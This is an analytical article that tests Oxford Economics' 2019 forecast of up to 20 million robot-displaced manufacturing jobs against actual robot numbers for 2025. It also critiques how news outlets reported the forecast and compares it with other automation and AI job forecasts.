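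Oxford Economics nevertheless advised governments against slowing the adoption of robots. It wanted them to find the most vulnerable areas early, spend money there on infrastructure and training, and consider new forms of welfare such as a universal basic income. *Industrial robots may displace 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030* (Urquhart, 2019) also lists advice for other groups. For example, employers should tell workers directly about their plans for robots, and technology companies could share profits. Most of this advice would make sense even if the worldwide loss were much smaller, because it depends on the differences between regions.

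### The projection against the robots in use in 2025

Oxford Economics expected robots to spread faster because they were becoming cheaper and more capable, while wages in China were rising. The price argument looks weak, since Supply Chain Digest reports that the average robot's price fell by 11% between 2011 and 2016, or only about 2% a year.

The summary doesn't give a year for the 2.25 million robots. If that was the stock at the end of 2018, it would have to grow 17% a year to reach 14.75 million by the end of 2030, and 20% a year to reach 20 million. The stock had more than doubled since 2010, growing roughly 10% a year, so even the lower scenario assumed a sharp acceleration.

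The acceleration didn't happen. The table compares the actual robot stock at the end of 2025 with what it would have been under steady growth towards each of Oxford's totals. Oxford may have expected more of the growth to come closer to 2030.

| | Robots at the end of 2025 | Net additions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Path to 14.75 million | 6.7 million | 1.95 million needed, 2026–2030 |
| Path to 20 million | 8.1 million | 3 million needed, 2026–2030 |
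| Actual | 5 million | about 420,000 in 2025 |

The industry's own forecasts fall far short of the required additions. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, and many of those robots will only replace old ones. If factories installed 806,000 robots every year from 2026 to 2030 and retired none, they would have only 9 million. If the stock keeps growing by 420,000 a year, they will have a little over 7 million, about what Oxford Economics would have forecast by extending the growth of the 2010s at 10% a year.

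China has come closest to the forecast. If its robot stock had grown at a constant percentage rate from 450,000 towards eight million in 2030, it would have had about 1.9 million robots at the end of 2024. It had around 2 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), so the shortfall up to then was outside China. But constant percentage growth requires larger additions each year, and China would have to add more than a million robots a year to reach eight million by 2030. It installed 354,000 in 2025.

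Oxford Economics thought eight million robots in China was plausible because it would bring the country's robot density close to the EU average. The IFR's revised density implies that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers, so eight million robots would be roughly 650 per 10,000 workers. Germany, which is well above the EU average, had 449 in 2024. China's density would be close to the EU average only if European factories also bought robots very quickly.

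The American forecast has fared worse. If each robot displaces 1.6 jobs, a loss of 1.7 million jobs requires more than a million additional robots, but the United States had only about 390,000 robots in total in 2024.

Applying Oxford's multiplier to the robots that factories really added gives a much smaller loss than the headline:

(5 million − 2.25 million) × 1.6 = 4.4 million jobs

If the stock of robots reaches 7.1 million in 2030, the total will be about 7.8 million jobs, roughly 40% of the forecast. Both this figure and the 4.4 million are calculated from the estimate that each additional robot displaces 1.6 manufacturing jobs, not from counts of people who lost their jobs, so they are only as accurate as that estimate. For robots to displace 20 million jobs with a stock of 7.1 million, each additional robot would have to displace about four manufacturing jobs.

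### Oxford's review of its forecast

James Lambert, Oxford Economics' director of economic consulting for Asia, had presented the original findings on BBC radio and returned to the forecast in December 2024. In *AI and robots in 2025*, Lambert (2024) wrote that the prediction of rapid robot adoption in manufacturing "was on target" and that robots were changing the world "ahead of schedule". He repeated the figure of 20 million jobs unchanged.

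The review doesn't compare the projected number of robots with the actual number. The IFR put the stock at 4.664 million for 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, so factories had about 4.28 million at the end of 2023, the latest year with published data when Lambert wrote. Steady growth would have required 4.9 million by then to reach 14.75 million, or 5.6 million to reach 20 million. Adoption had been rapid, and the gap was still fairly small for the lower scenario, but "on target" is too generous because the stock was growing at about half the necessary rate.

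Lambert cited the surge in robot density in countries such as China and South Korea as evidence. China's density had risen, but the IFR's later revision showed that the figures available in 2024 greatly overstated its level. In any case, rising density is consistent with almost any forecast of growth.

Lambert also cited robots that deliver groceries and look after the elderly. The IFR classes these as service robots, so they don't count toward the stock that Oxford had projected. He thought Oxford had underestimated how quickly generative AI would mature and improve robots. He now thought jobs in finance and journalism were at risk as well. The 20 million did not include those jobs, because Oxford's 2019 figures covered hardware in industry.

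## How the forecasts were reported and how they compare with forecasts about AI

Oxford Economics qualified its figure of 20 million lost jobs in three ways. It wrote "up to", it measured the losses against the number of jobs there would be in 2030 without additional robots, and it expected robots to create jobs elsewhere "at a rate comparable to the pace of job destruction". None of the news stories compared below kept all three qualifications, and some journalists added errors.

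### What journalists kept and dropped

BBC News, in *Robots 'to replace up to 20 million factory jobs' by 2030* (2019), kept "up to" and reported that the world would gain jobs as fast as it lost them, but didn't explain what baseline the loss was measured against. Bloomberg's story, which also ran in the South China Morning Post as *Robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030*, correctly described manufacturing as 8.5% smaller than "if robots were not remaking the market". But it dropped "up to", and it mentioned a boost to the economy without adding that Oxford expected about as many new jobs as lost ones.

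The technology site TechRepublic kept the words "up to" and mentioned the new jobs, but it blamed artificial intelligence and machine learning as well as robots. Oxford had estimated the effect of industrial robots only. Good Morning America's *Robots could replace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030* changed "up to" to "about 20 million". A story by the news agency AFP, which the Oman Observer ran as *Robots to take 20m jobs by 2030* (2019), changed it to "some 20 million".

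Fox Business' *Robots could take 20M manufacturing jobs by 2030, report claims* changed "as many as" 20 million robots to "at least" 20 million. It also printed both of Oxford's figures for China, 14 million robots and close to eight million, without mentioning that they conflict. Business Insider India's *Robots are on their way to taking 20 million manufacturing jobs* (2019) had the fewest caveats, leaving out both "up to" and any mention of new jobs.

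| Outlet | Jobs lost by 2030 | How it explained the 8.5% | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | up to 20 million | no percentage | as many as lost |
| South China Morning Post (Bloomberg) | 20 million | compared with no additional robots | not mentioned |
| TechRepublic | up to 20 million | the workforce "will shrink" | about as many as lost |
| Good Morning America | about 20 million | no percentage | about as many as lost |
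| Oman Observer (AFP) | some 20 million | no percentage | about as many as lost |
| Fox Business | an estimated 20 million | no percentage | some, with no rate |
| Business Insider India | 20 million | a share of the workforce | not mentioned |

The comparison was probably already missing from Oxford's press release. Prolific London printed a text that still contains the words "our econometric", so it almost certainly came from that release. According to the text, the manufacturing workforce "will be 8.5% smaller by 2030" if robots keep spreading at their recent rate, and TechRepublic's sentence is nearly identical.

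The condition also looks wrong. If the growth since 2010 continued until 2030, Oxford's multiplier would give a loss of just under 8 million jobs, or 3.3% of manufacturing employment.

Omitting "up to" probably did little harm, because 20 million seems to have been Oxford's central forecast. It was worse to omit the comparison, because the 8.5% then looked like a fall from the 2019 level.

### Five million jobs and other errors

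Business Insider India made the largest numerical error. It gave Oxford's estimate that the United States had lost 260,000 manufacturing jobs to automation since 2000, but a few paragraphs later it blamed robots for the loss of 5 million, in a sentence missing a verb ("Robots have 5 million American manufacturing jobs since 2000"). The article equates the 5 million with a decline of nearly 30%, so the number is apparently the whole fall in American manufacturing employment from all causes.

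Five million jobs is 19 times Oxford's estimate of 260,000. At 1.6 jobs per robot, losing that many would have taken more than 3 million additional robots, and American factories had about 390,000 in total in 2024. Supply Chain Digest noted that 260,000 was about 2% of American manufacturing jobs.

Vision Systems Design contradicted both Oxford and itself. It wrote near the top of its article that growth creates jobs to replace the lost ones, but further down that the new jobs are unlikely to equal the 20 million. NBC left the word "manufacturing" out of its headline, *Robots could take over 20 million jobs by 2030, experts say* (2019), but included it in the first sentence. MR Magazine's *Robots Will Take 20 Million Manufacturing Jobs In The Next 10 Years* (2019), a summary of a Fast Company story, presented the forecast as a certainty.

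The BBC also made a subtler mistake about the economic gains. It wrote that a 30% rise in robot installations would add $5 trillion to world GDP, but Oxford meant installations 30% above its baseline forecast. Annual installations rose by about 55% between 2017 and 2025, so if the BBC's wording were right, the $5 trillion gain should already have occurred.

A Guardian column, archived by News Sniffer as *The robots are definitely coming*, presented the report as a forecast about "Automation 2.0". The columnist's definition of the term, reproduced on the blog theworker1891 (2019), is machine learning and big data aimed at white-collar jobs. Oxford's 20 million were factory workers, so the columnist used a forecast about robot arms in an argument about software.

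### How Oxford reused the figure

Oxford Economics also dropped its own qualifications over time. During the pandemic, it wrote that industrial robots "could displace 20 million jobs globally by 2030", which it equated with 8.5% of the total manufacturing workforce. It left out "up to" and the comparison with what 2030 would look like without more robots. Lambert also left out "up to" in his 2024 review.

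### Why the figure can't be ranked beside others

Business Insider India listed Oxford's forecast with three others, as if they were competing estimates of the same thing. One was McKinsey's, which the article gave as 800 million people "out of a job" by 2030. Meyer (2017), in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, reported McKinsey's estimate as the automation of between 400 million and 800 million of today's jobs. Business Insider India had used only the top of that range and counted automated jobs as unemployed people, though someone whose job disappears may find another.

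The accounting firm PwC's forecast of 7 million displaced jobs covered only the United Kingdom and ran to 2037. The World Economic Forum had predicted that half of companies would cut their full-time workforce by 2022, which is the share of companies making cuts, not the number of jobs lost.

Oxford's figure covers one sector and one kind of machine, and it leaves out jobs gained elsewhere. McKinsey's 800 million is forty times as large, but the two forecasts can't be ranked by pessimism on that basis. A fair ranking would need forecasts that cover the same places, dates and technologies and treat new jobs in the same way.

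### Four ways to forecast job losses

The methods behind such figures differ at least as much as their scope.

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot counts | additional robots and jobs per robot | jobs displaced, compared with no additional robots | omits software and depends on projected robot numbers |
| Task exposure | ratings of what machines could do in each occupation | share of jobs that machines could take over | omits adoption and the jobs that automation creates |
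| Employer surveys | companies' staffing expectations and current numbers of workers | jobs created and lost | expectations change quickly |
| Expert forecasts | judgements about technology and the economy | employment or the labour force in a given year | the answers are opinions, and many are untestable for decades |

The best-known exposure figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2013 put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, points out that they called these jobs "potentially automatable" over the next "decade or two", and that the United States had 17 million more jobs a decade later. The job growth shows that the 47% works poorly as a forecast of unemployment. It doesn't refute their estimate, because employers may not automate a job that a machine could do, and employment can grow for other reasons.

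Estimates of how many jobs are exposed to automation also vary widely. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classed only 14% of jobs in its member countries as highly automatable, meaning they had at least a 70% probability of being automated. A 2018 article on the website The Verge Today reported this as "around 66 million job losses", which repeats the confusion between jobs that machines could do and jobs that will disappear.

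Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that exposure figures are of little use for judging the overall effect of automation, because they leave out how other industries and occupations respond. Suppose a restaurant chain replaces its cashiers with kiosks, spends the savings on new branches and moves the cashiers into the kitchens. An exposure study would count every cashier's job as at risk but leave out the new kitchen jobs.

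Robot counts also leave out software. Supply Chain Digest pointed out in 2019 that Oxford had not considered software robots. The French credit insurer Coface estimated in 2026 that AI agents could automate 14% to 19% of work tasks, depending on the country. It found the greatest potential for automation in non-routine cognitive work, often in well-paid jobs such as engineering, whereas industrial robots had mostly taken over routine work. If that is right, a forecast based on robot numbers would miss most of the people AI agents affect.

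Oxford Economics has since used the exposure method itself, concluding in February 2026 that about a fifth of American jobs were highly vulnerable to robots and other automation over the next two decades, according to CBS News' *20% of U.S. jobs are highly vulnerable to robots and automation*. Its economist Nico Palesch rated more than 800 occupations by what the work involves and whether suitable machines are on sale. Benzinga reports that the vulnerable share in manufacturing was 51.1%.

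If 260,000 jobs were 2% of American factory employment, the total was about 13 million, and 51.1% of that would be around 6.6 million jobs. Oxford's robot-based forecast for American manufacturing was 1.7 million jobs lost by 2030. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Palesch estimated what machines could take over and stressed that vulnerability doesn't mean "an imminent jobs collapse". But a newspaper comparing them could easily report, mistakenly, that Oxford had quadrupled its forecast.

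### What employers expect

By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030, with 170 million created and 92 million lost. The Forum asked employers which roles they expected to grow or shrink, then applied their answers to the number of workers in those roles worldwide.

Technology is only one of the causes included in the Forum's estimate, along with the green transition, ageing populations, trade disputes and the economy. Farmworkers alone account for 35 million additional jobs. The estimate covers roles with 1.18 billion workers, and the Forum warns against treating it as comprehensive.

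Employers surveyed by the Forum expected robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million jobs, more than any other technology. They expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. The robot figure is the better one to compare with Oxford's, but the comparison is still difficult because the Forum counted all industries, subtracted new jobs and included machines such as self-driving vehicles.

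Its 5 million is close to what Oxford's multiplier gives for recent robot numbers. If the stock grows from 4.66 million robots at the end of 2024 to 7.1 million in 2030, the additional robots would displace about 3.9 million manufacturing jobs. I wouldn't read much into the similarity, because the 5 million is a net loss across the economy and the 3.9 million is a gross loss in factories.

Employers know their own plans, but those plans change. In the Forum's 2023 report, employers expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers. Two years later, the Forum's report ranked the role just outside the ten fastest-declining, and the Forum thinks generative AI may be the reason.

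### What experts expect from AI

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast the American economy up to 2050. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the respondents included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding track records and 401 members of the public.

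The respondents first gave their overall expectations, then repeated the forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each scenario included robots, which can unload dishwashers in some homes if progress is slow and help in any home or factory in the world if it is rapid. An ability counted only if the machine was as cheap and reliable as a person.

The experts expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The median economist gave this rapid-progress scenario a probability of about 14%, according to the trade magazine HRD. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected participation to fall to 58.3% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing.

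The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' forecasts ran from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

This division of the question resembles the formula for robots, with AI's capabilities in place of ΔR and the economic effect of those capabilities in place of j, though capability is not the same as adoption. The most visible error in the robot forecasts was in the number of machines. Most of the experts' disagreement about AI would remain even if they knew its future capabilities perfectly.

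### From factory robots to services and humanoids

In 2021, Oxford Economics extended the robot method to the rest of the economy by modelling a scenario in which robots spread through services as they had through manufacturing. Its economists entered assumptions about the effects of higher robot density on employment, wages and productivity into the Global Economic Model.

The calculation depends on an advance in AI that can't be predicted from the factory data. Robots spread through manufacturing because they could repeat programmed movements, but shops, hospitals and customer service would need robots capable of what Oxford called "advanced cognitive tasks". The scenario also assumes that services would be automated by robots rather than software.

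Oxford cited historical precedent in calling the scenario unlikely, but didn't rule it out because technology was improving so fast. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) gave better reasons than precedent, because it named conditions that economists can check as data come in. For mass unemployment to happen, AI would have to raise productivity enormously and mainly replace workers instead of helping them. Oxford saw plenty of evidence of AI helping workers, but conceded that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies.

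Forecasters have also begun to project the number of humanoid robots. Fiotakis, Keller and Todorova (2026), in *Robots roll out, economies rewire*, a summary of research at the bank Barclays, projected up to 24 million humanoids at work in China by 2035. The summary treats them as additional workers, equal to about 4% of the labour force, that would help ease labour shortages in an ageing country. It doesn't mention IFR data or multiply the number of robots by a number of jobs lost per robot.

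That conversion implies a labour force of 600 million. China's is above 700 million, so Barclays may have assumed that a humanoid does more work than a person. Barclays' *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026) describes humanoids as performing "full jobs, rather than isolated tasks". In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, robots take over particular tasks and people keep the rest.

Reaching the projected number would take even faster growth than Oxford's forecast did. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids worldwide in 2025, by the IFR's count. Even if every humanoid went to China and none wore out, sales would have to more than double every year for ten years to reach 24 million. Economists also cannot yet use the methods they applied to industrial robots to estimate how many jobs a humanoid displaces, because too few humanoids have been at work for the effect to show up in employment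 data.
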